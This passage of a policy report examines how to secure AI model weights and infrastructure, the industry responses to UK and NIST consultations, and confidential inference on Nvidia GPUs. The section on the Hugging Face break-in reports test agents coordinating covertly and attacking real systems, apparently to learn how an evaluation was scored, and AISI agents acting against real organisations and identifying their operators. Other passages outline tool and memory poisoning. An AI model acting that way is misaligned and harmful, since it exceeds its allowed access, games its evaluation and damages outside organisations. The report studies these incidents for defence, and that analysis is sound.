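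The limit also has to grow with the number of customers. At the rate assumed above, a service with a million simultaneous conversations sends out 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who could hide the stolen data in 1% of that traffic would finish in under six days. The operator could respond by giving each group of servers its own small allowance, so that a thief who controls one group has to use a slow link again.

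Such a delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. The limit also doesn't stop someone from physically removing a disk.

### Rights management for weights

Film studios use digital rights management to supply films that customers can watch but, in theory, cannot copy. The studio encrypts the film, and an approved player receives the key and decrypts the film only during playback. Pirates have often defeated such schemes because the customer owns the player and has plenty of time to take it apart. Once pirates have one decrypted copy, they can duplicate it for everyone else.

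Weights are in some ways easier to protect than films. The accelerators that run them are in guarded buildings, and the owner can withhold the key from any machine that fails attestation. The owner can also make keys expire, so that a server it no longer trusts cannot load the weights again. The software on an approved server can be written to answer prompts but not to export the model. However, companies have legitimate reasons to export weights, such as making backups or moving to another site, and each exception gives an attacker a possible way to steal them. As with films, changing the keys does not protect a decrypted copy that has already leaked.

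The government also wants this technology to verify that a system is running exactly the approved weights. Hashing can do this without rereading the whole model at every check. Suppose the owner divides a terabyte of weights into about a million one-megabyte blocks and computes the digest of each. The owner then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this with the results for about 20 rounds, until a single digest remains, and signs it. Changing any parameter in the model would change this final digest. To check a block, a server hashes it, combines the result with one stored digest from each round, about 20 in total, and compares the outcome with the signed digest.

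Checking the weights' signature at loading protects against someone swapping or altering them after approval. If a saboteur planted a backdoor during training, the owner would sign the sabotaged weights and every later check would pass. Like measured boot, a check at loading misses later changes in memory. Companies often fine-tune models or convert them to another number format for a different chip, and each new version needs its own approval.

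### Monitoring the links between accelerators

A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so operators split it across many, which constantly exchange intermediate results over special links, such as Nvidia's NVLink between chips and InfiniBand or fast Ethernet between servers. A common speed for one network port is 400 gigabits per second. At that speed, the terabyte of weights that took 9.3 days to leave the building could move between servers in 20 seconds.

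Operators get these speeds partly by bypassing the software that usually monitors network traffic. With remote direct memory access, a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's processor or operating system. A security program on the operating system may therefore record nothing when a compromised server copies weights from another server. The government wants to detect this kind of lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one machine to others.

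Checking the contents of every message would be too slow, so monitoring has to rely mainly on which machines communicate, when, and how much they send. This is easier for AI workloads because they are fairly regular. Training repeats much the same pattern of exchanges at each step, and a server answering prompts should rarely need to read the entire model from storage after it has started. A large read at an unusual time is worth investigating, though it could also happen because the operator is moving work to other machines after a hardware failure.

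Operators can monitor network traffic in the switches, or on network cards with their own processors, so that an attacker who controls a server doesn't also control its monitor. They can also block connections between machines that don't need to communicate. Confidential computing across several chips may require encrypting the links between them, which hides the contents of the traffic from the monitors but leaves its timing and volume visible.

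### Telemetry across the whole system

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and logs that machines send to a central system. In an AI data centre, it can include firmware digests, user logins, network connections, the jobs assigned to each chip and the tools each agent uses. The government wants visibility across the whole system because data from a single layer often doesn't reveal a problem. For example, it may be normal for an agent to run a script, for a process to open a connection or for a server to send 50 megabytes to an unfamiliar address. An analyst who can link all three to the same agent has more reason to worry. Linking them requires accurate clocks and common identifiers across products from several suppliers.

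The volume of data makes monitoring difficult. If 10,000 servers each produce one record per second, analysts receive 864 million records a day. A detector that wrongly flags one record in a million would still raise 864 false alarms a day. The government asks how to collect more data, which data are useful, and what is feasible at scale.

The logs also need protection, since intruders often try to delete evidence of what they did. A data diode can carry log entries to a separate store that the monitored machines cannot alter, and a running hash like the one in a TPM can reveal whether someone has edited the history. Logs of prompts create a different risk, because they hold a second copy of the customers' secrets that a thief could steal.

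### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents provided a test of the fourth threat. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that OpenAI admitted a combination of its models had breached Hugging Face and reached its production database. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

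According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The government had anticipated this type of harm, but its wording does not quite cover this case because it referred to deployed agents, and OpenAI was still testing these. Outsiders also needed protection from the model here, while most of the eight areas aim to protect the model from outside threats.

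Telemetry seems the most relevant area, because OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended, and after the victim had gone public. A system that linked each agent's actions to its network connections might have raised an alarm during the attack. Cross-domain solutions could have helped prevent the attack, since a gateway that allowed traffic only to approved destinations would have blocked the agents' connections to Hugging Face, provided it covered every route out of the test environment. A bandwidth limit alone would have done little, because a 10-kilobyte attack script passes through a 10-megabit-per-second link in 8 milliseconds.

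Interconnect monitoring might have revealed the agents' exchanges, but only if they travelled over monitored links. Attestation could have confirmed that the test environment matched its approved configuration before the agents started, but it would not have shown how the agents behaved afterwards.

The other four areas would probably have made little difference, because rights management, confidential computing, cryptography and defences against model extraction all keep models or data away from unauthorised people. Confidential computing could even have made the agents harder to supervise.

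The break-in was one of many incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It adds that Irregular, the company whose staff helped write RAND's 2026 list of priorities, was evaluating the agents involved in several of the industry's incidents.

AISI, one of the three bodies behind the British call, has had the same problem. It disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and on 1 October it described security changes to its test environment and the work that remained. In April it had reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified AISI by name and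 inferred who was operating it. An agent can learn such things from clues left inside the sandbox even when outgoing traffic is limited.

### Money before and after the call

Several months earlier, a small British funding call, the innovation company Plexal's *Opportunity Call*, had touched on confidential computing. Plexal worked on it with the network equipment maker Cisco and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership between government, universities and industry. Applications opened in June 2025, and the ten-week programme ran from August to October. It offered UK-based companies funding, mentoring from Cisco and a test harness for demonstrating their products.

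One of the call's three topics was confidential computing and retrieval for AI agents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. The organisers wanted agents to retrieve only what they had permission to see, from sources nobody had tampered with, and to process sensitive data in isolation. Their suggested projects included detecting false information planted in an agent's memory, tracing where data came from, and logging what each agent retrieved. They didn't mention TEEs or attestation in any of their suggestions, so a successful project could have improved access control for agents without advancing confidential computing.

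The government planned to use responses to the 2026 call to refine its research priorities and shape "near-term technical pilot activity", including tests in a controlled environment. It also said it might publish a short, anonymous summary of the themes. The landing page for *Secure AI infrastructure* showed no update by 20 May 2026, and AISI's list of blog posts contained nothing about the programme by 25 November. AISI does publicise some of its other research funding, such as the 60 AI alignment projects it announced in February under a £27 million scheme. AISI may have good reasons to keep quiet about a programme run with the NCSC, so the silence is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Without published updates, though, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight areas has reached a pilot.

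In June, the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) allocated £18 million to hardware security research, less than 2% of a package worth over £1.1 billion, but did not mention the programme. The plan emphasises memory security and CHERI, a British processor technology. On an ordinary processor, a faulty program can read past the end of its own block of memory. CHERI attaches limits to each memory address a program uses, and the processor prevents access outside them. This could remove many of the bugs that attackers use to break into the software that handles weights, but it would not hide the weights from a data centre's owner or prove to an outsider which model ran.

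The government may have more influence through the plan's larger budgets. It intends to spend £400 million on specialised chips for a new public supercomputer, and says it can set security expectations for the systems it buys. The plan does not commit to requiring attestation in those chips, but such a requirement would give manufacturers a commercial reason to provide it.

The plan also contains £120 million for AI hardware innovation. This is separate from the additional £120 million that AISI received in the October 2026 Budget, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. The AISI money comes on top of the £240 million in the 2025 settlement that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* reports that the Treasury said the new money would help AISI develop standards to guard against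 the risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions only AISI's work testing models before release. Neither article links any of the £120 million to secure infrastructure, and no public breakdown had done so by early December 2026.

The Budget put more identifiable money into the fourth threat, with £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. Earlier that month, AI minister Kanishka Narayan suggested in a speech that the UK could use its experience in chip design to build up AI verification, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. ARIA, a public research funder, already has its own programme on AI verification. The government published the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026),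 under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. DSIT is not named, which suggests that another department may now be responsible for DSIT's share of the programme.

On 2 December, the government awarded the first contracts from a separate £180 million scheme for buying British AI research and development. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* names the winners as Arondite, which will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and Doubleword, which aims to make the government's AI computing cheaper. It does not describe either project as protecting model weights.

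## What industry told the UK and US governments

Only two organisations appear to have published their replies to the UK call. They are the Confidential Computing Consortium, which represents chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, and HackerOne (2026), which runs security testing programmes. No chip maker, cloud company, AI laboratory or university seems to have released its own. According to a notice for its *Member roundtable* (2026), the trade association techUK collected its members' views in an hour-long online meeting on 17 February, but it does not seem to have published a reply either. The government may hold many more replies. It warned respondents that the Freedom of Information Act could apply, so researchers might still obtain some of them.

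Officials need evidence from vendors because outsiders can learn only a limited amount by testing finished chips. A manufacturer knows how its processors store their signing keys, which flaws it has fixed and what its next generation will be able to do. But it also profits if officials conclude that its products are necessary. The replies are most credible where an organisation admits a weakness in the technology it promotes, since it has no commercial reason to invent one.

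### The consortium's answer to the UK

The Confidential Computing Consortium applied its technology to five of the eight research areas: trusted computing, rights management, confidential computing, cryptography and adversarial defence. It did not address cross-domain solutions, interconnect monitoring or telemetry.

Its main proposal, a familiar one, is to release decryption keys only to machines that pass attestation. Until then, the model's owner keeps the keys in a hardware security module. The consortium contrasts this cryptographic guarantee with the contracts and certificates cloud companies offer today, which are promises about how their staff will behave.

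The consortium also wants research on attestation reports that work across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia hardware. Gekker and colleagues proposed a common format too, so the idea has support beyond the vendors. A common format would make the reports easier to read, but it would not give the UK a unified "root of trust", as the consortium suggests, because a report from an AMD chip would still depend on AMD's keys.

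The government asked what a model's answers reveal to attackers. The consortium conceded that "API-based extraction cannot be fully prevented" (an API is the interface through which customers' software sends queries). It noted that such extraction is slow, whereas copying a machine's memory yields a perfect copy of the weights. TEEs can block memory copying, but the consortium could only recommend adding query limits and monitoring to defend against extraction through answers.

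It similarly conceded that an enclave does not prevent memory poisoning. An attacker might plant an instruction in a document that an agent summarises in its long-term notes, and days later the agent reads the note and acts on it. The enclave protects the poisoned note like any other data.

The government had asked specifically how to make confidential computing more resistant to side channels. The consortium did not mention them.

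### Post-quantum cryptography

The Confidential Computing Consortium's response differs most clearly from what the UK government asked in the area titled "Advanced cryptography". The government asked how techniques "such as privacy-enhancing computation" could reduce the exposure of data and models. The obvious examples are homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation, but the consortium mentioned neither and discussed post-quantum cryptography instead. The area's title was broad enough to cover that topic. However, both omitted techniques could replace TEEs for some purposes, so the consortium, which promotes TEEs, is not the best source of advice about these alternatives.

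Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers. When two computers open a secure connection, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt their traffic with that key. The older methods of agreeing on a key are safe because ordinary computers cannot factor very large numbers, or solve certain related problems, in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. No publicly known machine is large enough yet, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it when one exists.

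To prevent this, the consortium recommends ML-KEM, a method standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It relies on equations that contain small errors. School algebra quickly solves 3x + 5y = 31 and 2x + y = 9, giving x = 2 and y = 5. If someone first adds an unknown error of −1, 0 or 1 to each right-hand side, there are nine combinations of errors to consider. With 500 equations there would be 3 to the power of 500. The best known attacks are much faster than trying every combination, but they would still take far too long, even on a quantum computer.

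ML-KEM protects a prompt or a file of weights while it crosses a network. The receiving machine then decrypts it, so anyone who can read that machine's memory can still see it. Adopting ML-KEM also doesn't protect traffic that was encrypted with older methods and has already been recorded.

Post-quantum encryption probably benefits customers more than model owners. A medical record can remain sensitive for decades, while today's weights will probably be worth little by the time a quantum computer can decrypt them. A quantum computer could also forge a manufacturer's signature and make an ordinary machine look like an enclave, so the consortium wants post-quantum methods in attestation as well. Forgery is a less urgent threat than recorded traffic because an attacker can't forge signatures until a quantum computer exists, but chips with older keys built in may still be in use by then.

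### HackerOne's answer, and the questions nobody answered

HackerOne recommended four measures and did not relate them to the eight areas. It said companies should hire red teams to attack their systems as a real adversary would, set up disclosure programmes for outsiders to report flaws, and pay bug bounties for such reports. It also recommended legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. HackerOne sells services for the first three measures and offers governments its own legal framework as a model for the fourth.

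The advice is still relevant, because the call asked what testing would build confidence in a security product. Attestation can confirm that a server is running approved software, but someone has to attack that software to find out whether it is secure, and researchers may hesitate to do so if they fear prosecution. But HackerOne's only example is a public contest in which researchers looked for bias in Twitter's algorithms. Anyone with an account can examine what a social network shows its users, whereas testing an AI cluster's firmware requires access to expensive hardware, and HackerOne did not explain how researchers would get it.

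| What the government asked | Confidential Computing Consortium | HackerOne |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity and timelines | Points to "advanced" open-source software, without dates | Promises an immediate effect, without dates |
| Cost and loss of speed | No answer | No answer |
| What operators can retrofit | No answer | No answer |
| Evidence and testing | Attestation before any release of keys | Red teams and bounties, with one example |
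| Likely customers | Security and data chiefs, especially in defence, health and the public sector | No answer |
| Appropriate investment | No answer | No answer |
| Existing British strengths | No answer | No answer |

Both HackerOne and the consortium had room to address the gaps within the five-page limit, since HackerOne used only three pages and the consortium printed its paragraph on current safeguards twice. Some figures were easy to find, such as the overhead below 7% that Allen and colleagues report for one model. The consortium's members compete with one another and may not want to pool their internal measurements, but officials cannot judge which technologies are ready for a pilot without such figures.

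### The US request on AI agents

The American request was narrower, covering only AI agents that can change things outside themselves, for example by sending emails or editing a database. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January. NIST asked about risks that come from the model, such as hidden instructions in a web page, backdoors planted during training, and models that pursue the wrong goal without any attacker. It did not focus on weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login systems and memory management. Comments closed on 9 March, and NIST said it would post all relevant ones unredacted, so outsiders can compare what companies said.

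The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, like its reply to the UK government, treats cloud operators who can read a machine's memory as a central threat. Because such operators endanger a payroll database as much as an AI agent, much of the response falls outside the risks NIST had singled out.

The consortium discusses some threats specific to agents. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software. An attacker can "poison" a tool by hiding instructions in the description that the model reads. The consortium claims that running the tool servers in attested enclaves prevents this. As with any attested program, a tool that was already malicious when the company approved it would still pass attestation. The consortium also warns elsewhere in the reply that a vulnerable tool server inside an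 enclave puts the agent's whole workload at risk.

NIST asked 24 questions and marked nine as priorities. The consortium answered 15, leaving out three of the priorities: how to assess a particular agent, how to restrict where it can act, and how to undo what it has done. It also skipped the question about where research should concentrate. When NIST asked how mature the methods for monitoring agents were, the consortium replied that confidential computing is widely deployed, although it had just explained that confidential computing prevents the memory inspection many monitoring tools rely on.

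### Weaknesses the consortium admitted to NIST

NIST's detailed questions drew out several problems missing from the reply to the UK government. The Confidential Computing Consortium told NIST that TEEs do not protect against all physical attacks, though it mentioned none of the attacks researchers had demonstrated in 2025, which a later section describes.

The consortium also reported flaws in attested TLS. TLS encrypts ordinary web connections, and the attested version adds evidence about the software at the other end. The consortium said that existing designs vary in quality and that some are open to relay attacks. In such an attack, a customer unknowingly connects to the attacker's machine and sends it a fresh random number. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine enclave and passes back the signed evidence. Because the signature is valid and the number is fresh, the customer sends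 the secret data to the attacker's machine. To prevent this, the enclave can include its own connection's public key in the signed evidence, and the customer can check that the key matches the connection in use.

The consortium told the UK government that confidential inference would tie each connection to a verified enclave. It did not mention that some existing protocols fail to do this reliably.

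Updating an agent is also difficult. Engineers may have to encrypt the agent's working memory, move it to a new enclave with the corrected software and decrypt it there. This can require a separate "migration enclave" to handle the keys, which must also work correctly.

*Securing the Agentic Future*, the consortium's public summary of both replies, mentions the difficulties with monitoring and updates but omits the flaws in attested TLS, the limits on physical protection and the concession that extraction through an API cannot be fully prevented. Officials who read only the summary would get a more favourable picture than those who read the full replies.

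The consortium also asked the US government to define a standard of "Level X Confidentiality" for services whose provider is technically unable to see customers' data. The standard would give buyers a clearer test than a company's assurances, and it would increase demand for products the consortium's members sell.

### What the other companies told NIST

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, counts more than 80 substantive comments. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Intel all replied. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing guidance instead of building a new framework.

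The commenters broadly agreed that the main threat was prompt injection through material an agent reads. Some cited evidence that attackers who adapt to a model's defences defeat them more than 90% of the time. Several therefore wanted at least one check that follows fixed rules and runs outside the model. Other common requests included verifiable identities for agents, minimal permissions, isolation, and monitoring that can reverse harmful actions.

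Confidential computing is not among the most common requests, though the digest does not list the consortium's filing and other commenters may also have raised the subject. The list suggests that most companies worry more about what agents do than about who can read the agents' memory. Even Intel, which makes TEEs, answered only the last group of questions, on policy, research and collaboration.

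Companies that run agents have evidence nobody else can supply. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the search company Perplexity's reply, draws on agents used by millions of people and thousands of businesses. Four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that federal rules for handling security incidents do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

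Academics also responded. *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) comes from the Computing Research Association, which has over 270 member organisations, some of them industrial. "CCC" here is the Computing Community Consortium, which is unrelated to confidential computing. Trade associations mostly wanted voluntary guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them much safer.

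Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that voluntary guidance will stay voluntary, because courts may use a NIST standard to decide whether a company was negligent, and government buyers and insurers may require it. They are not very worried at present that one company will dictate the rules, because the commenters sell many different parts of an agent system and no single part is concentrated enough. They see more risk in the choice of standard. If NIST adopted one company's design for agent identities, for example, every other company would have to build to it, and the company that designed it would gain a lasting advantage. Their argument about concentration is weaker for confidential computing, because the consortium names only four hardware makers whose attestation reports need to work together. A standard that required TEEs would make AI services dependent on a handful of such companies.

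### From submissions to policy

It is hard to tell whether any of this advice has changed policy. When Wallsten and Oh Lam wrote in June, NIST was still developing its guidance. The UK government published its hardware plan the same month, and it emphasized memory security and CHERI. Neither of the two published replies mentions CHERI, so they are unlikely to be the source of that emphasis.

The White House held an earlier consultation, asking for comments in February 2025 and publishing *America's AI Action Plan* that July. OpenAI (2025) sent a 15-page submission on 13 March, mostly about state regulation, exports, copyright, infrastructure and government purchasing. It suggested security requirements for data centres in allied countries, including protection of model weights and controls on staff. For countries with a poor record on export controls, it proposed "hardware-enabled mechanisms"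 to prevent the diversion of chips to China. It did not mention confidential computing, although trusted computing for accelerators had been first on OpenAI's list ten months earlier.

OpenAI also wanted a single "front door" to the federal government, and suggested that a reimagined AI Safety Institute might provide it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute in June and renamed it CAISI. According to the House Science Committee (2026), he made it industry's primary contact in government for AI testing and research. This is the closest match between the submission and later policy. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the change, but new administrations often remake their predecessors' institutions, and Just Security also lists Anthropic, Google, MITRE and several think tanks among those who submitted comments.

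The other requests match the plan less closely. OpenAI asked the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. MeriTalk reported that the plan proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats. American banks have had a similar centre since 1999, so officials could have proposed one without OpenAI's suggestion.

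OpenAI also asked for technical standards to safeguard frontier models. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes a recommendation that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies help lead work on new standards for high-security AI data centres. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* describes such data centres as being for military and intelligence use, a more specialised purpose than safeguarding frontier models. It also quotes a commitment to help companies protect their AI from hackers and insiders. RAND had called for protection against both in 2024.

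Shared wording is also weak evidence that OpenAI's submission influenced the plan. The plan calls for AI systems that are "secure-by-design, robust, and resilient", but NIST was already using "secure and resilient" in its framework for managing AI risks. The plan doesn't credit OpenAI, but that doesn't rule out influence, because OpenAI told the government it could reuse the submission without attribution. Proof would have to come from drafts, correspondence or the officials themselves.

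### Industry's own research money

The Confidential Computing Consortium has also awarded two university research grants of $45,500 each, chosen from 35 proposals by 32 organisations (*$91,000 in Grants*, 29 July 2026). The UK's £18 million hardware security programme is more than 200 times larger than the two grants combined. The consortium's members also do their own research, so the industry spends more than these grants.

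The Confidential Computing Consortium lists a selection committee made up of its executive director and one member each from TikTok, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The money goes to the universities as unrestricted gifts, and the consortium expects the winners to publish their findings. The committee was willing to choose research that could reflect badly on its members' products, since one of the projects could expose weaknesses in confidential GPUs, which Nvidia sells.

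In that project, David Oswald and Qifan Wang of Durham University will look for side channels in the way GPUs handle prompts. A key-value cache stores a language model's intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Some servers reuse these results when a later prompt begins with the same words, which makes the response faster. A GPU that processes 10,000 tokens a second would take 200 milliseconds to process a 2,000-token prompt, but only 20 if the first 1,800 tokens were in the cache. If customers share the cache, someone could submit a guess at a confidential document, and a faster response would mean that another customer had probably sent it recently.

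Oswald and Wang assume the attacker is a malicious cloud operator who can time the GPU's work and measure its power consumption. They will study whether these measurements reveal a prompt's length, where one request ends and the next begins, or whether the prompt is on a list of candidates. The UK government asked about side channels in January. The consortium left that question unanswered in February and is now paying for research on it.

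The other grant went to Chenghong Wang of Indiana University for Deko, a system for proving how someone produced a dataset. A hospital might require researchers to remove patients' names before using its records. A TEE can hide the records from the cloud operator, but it does not by itself prove that the researchers removed the names. Deko is meant to let the hospital check which records went in, which programs processed them and which privacy rules those programs enforced.

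## Confidential inference on AI chips

In 2024 OpenAI asked for accelerators that could prove their identity and decrypt incoming weights themselves. Nvidia now sells chips that can do much of this, and in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for AI services on such hardware. The design lets a customer and a model's owner use the same cloud server without revealing their secrets to the cloud company or to each other.

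### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants an AI laboratory's model to summarise a patient's notes on a rented server. The laboratory encrypts the model's weights with a random data key, then has a key management service (KMS) encrypt that key with a master key that never leaves the service. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can be kept in ordinary cloud storage, because neither can be decrypted without the KMS.

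1. The cloud company's loader program starts the enclave, which contains the software for running models but no weights.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the software's digest and the public key.
3. The enclave sends this document and the encrypted data key to the KMS. If the signature is valid and the digest is on the approved list, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
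4. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.
5. The hospital's software asks the enclave for an attestation document and checks it.
6. The hospital's software encrypts the notes so that only the enclave can unlock them, and sends them to the server.
7. The enclave decrypts the notes, runs the model and returns an encrypted summary that only the hospital can read.

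The first four steps normally happen once, when the server starts. The cloud company's programs relay every message but cannot read its contents. If an employee replaces the enclave's software with a version that copies the weights, the digest changes and the KMS withholds the data key. If the employee substitutes their own public key, the signature no longer matches the document.

The enclave's software must not contain any secrets, because the cloud company can read the file before starting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general loader that can run many different models. The laboratory can then release a new model without changing the software, so customers don't have to approve a new digest each time.

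### Where to keep the keys

The most convenient KMS is the cloud company's own, which may already be able to check an enclave's attestation. A laboratory that uses it depends on the cloud company not to misuse the keys, and on the security of its own cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over a laboratory's administrator account at Amazon. He finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the KMS policy to give himself access, and decrypts the weights without attacking the enclave.

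The laboratory could instead run a KMS on its own machine, so that the cloud company does not hold the keys. But the laboratory must then protect a connection over the internet and write its own code to check attestation documents, and a mistake in that code could release the weights to an impostor.

A KMS inside the enclave avoids that connection, and the keys never leave protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this arrangement. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the KMS would lose its keys if it stopped running.

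Wherever the KMS is, someone has to keep its list of approved software up to date. If the laboratory fixes a flaw in its enclave program but leaves the old version's digest on the list, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation, receive the data key and exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

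### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

A service can protect the weights without protecting the prompts. If the customer's encrypted connection ends at the cloud company's ordinary servers, the company can read every prompt, even though the weights stay encrypted until they reach the enclave. A service can also protect only the prompts. If it runs a freely available model, it has no weights to hide, but its customers may still want private conversations.

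A successful attack on one server usually harms the model's owner more than the customers, because the attacker sees only the prompts that reach that server but may get the entire model. Many servers hold the same weights, so a thief can pick the least protected one. However, prompts can spread to more places than weights, including caches, stored documents and outside tools, and the design has to protect all of these too.

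The laboratory audits the enclave's software for code that exports weights, and the hospital audits it for code that logs prompts. If the hospital can't inspect the software, it still has to trust the laboratory.

### Two ways to protect an accelerator

A CPU enclave does not automatically protect an accelerator, which is a separate device with its own memory. Some accelerators have built-in isolation, encryption and attestation. In the simplest design, only the accelerator can decrypt the data, and the CPU passes along encrypted messages. Usually, though, the CPU has to prepare prompts and schedule work, so it needs a TEE as well. The CPU's TEE decrypts the data, then encrypts it again for the accelerator.

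Other accelerators have no such protection. For these, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a "bridge" that gives the CPU enclave exclusive use of the accelerator. The CPU or the hypervisor blocks all other programs from accessing the accelerator. Alternatively, the operator can treat a whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the enclave.

| Design | Trusted computing base | Main weak points |
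|---|---|---|
| Protected accelerator alone | The accelerator, its firmware and the program on it | Leaves little work for the CPU, so most AI software would need changes |
| Protected accelerator and CPU | Both chips, the driver and the software in the CPU's TEE | A flaw in either chip or in the larger body of software |
| Bridge from a CPU enclave | The CPU, the unprotected accelerator, the link and whatever blocks other programs | Data cross the link unencrypted, and the accelerator cannot attest to its own state |
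| Bridge from a whole virtual machine | All of the above, plus the machine's operating system and services | The same, with more software to attack |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the bridge is "not airtight". It could still stop a dishonest administrator who has only software access, but someone who taps the connection could copy the weights. If the hypervisor enforces the bridge, the owner also has to trust the hypervisor, even though confidential computing was supposed to make that unnecessary.

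### How Nvidia protects its GPUs

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first GPU family with a TEE, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Hopper follows the design with TEEs on both the CPU and the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that the server also needs a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, which protect an entire virtual machine, and a hypervisor that supports them.

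Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the start-up process on the newer Blackwell GPUs. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU, where no software can read it. The GPU signs a report of its state, and Nvidia's attestation service compares that report and the CPU's measurements with reference values. The virtual machine can receive the keys to the model only after this check, which does not slow later requests.

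The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the encrypted data from the buffer and decrypts it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much encryption slows data transfer to a B200, a Blackwell GPU. Data reached the GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, filling its 183 gigabytes of memory would take 18 to 52 seconds instead of about 4. Most services can tolerate this delay because the weights stay on the GPU once loaded.

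Sources differ on whether data in the GPU's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say the weights remain encrypted there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that accelerators of this type hold unencrypted data in private memory. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the memory is safe because it is in the same package as the processor. If the data is unencrypted, customers depend on the GPU to block outside access and on the package to resist physical attack.

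### Confidential computing across several GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs connected by NVLink. By April 2026, confidential computing supported workloads on more than one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI published that month, states that it does not yet do so, repeating an outdated claim from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues.

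Nvidia's Hopper GPUs already had a limited version, a mode called Protected PCIe that places eight GPUs and four switches inside one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts the connection to the CPU but leaves NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, unencrypted for speed, so anyone able to tap those links could read the traffic.

Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but Nvidia didn't enable them for customers at first. In August 2025, Nvidia (2025) still listed the B200's confidential mode for one GPU only. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software now list the mode for several B200s working together. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer confirmed that full NVLink encryption worked on servers with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid also ran models on such a server.

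A server with eight B200s has almost 1,500 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-parameter, one-terabyte model from the earlier theft example with room left for intermediate results. Multi-GPU confidential inference is therefore available today, even for very large models.

Ansari is still largely right about frontier training, which uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Confidential mode stops GPUs from sending data directly to the network card, so the data have to take a slower route through the CPU at each end. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows work spread across servers.

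The next generation of Nvidia hardware extends the protected area to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia says the chips are in full production. The vendor Super Protocol (2026) says that Nvidia announced only a "bare metal" mode for the older Grace Blackwell racks, in which customers must build and secure the host operating system themselves. That mode has a larger trusted computing base than a confidential virtual machine. With either type of rack, training that extends beyond a single rack needs further safeguards.

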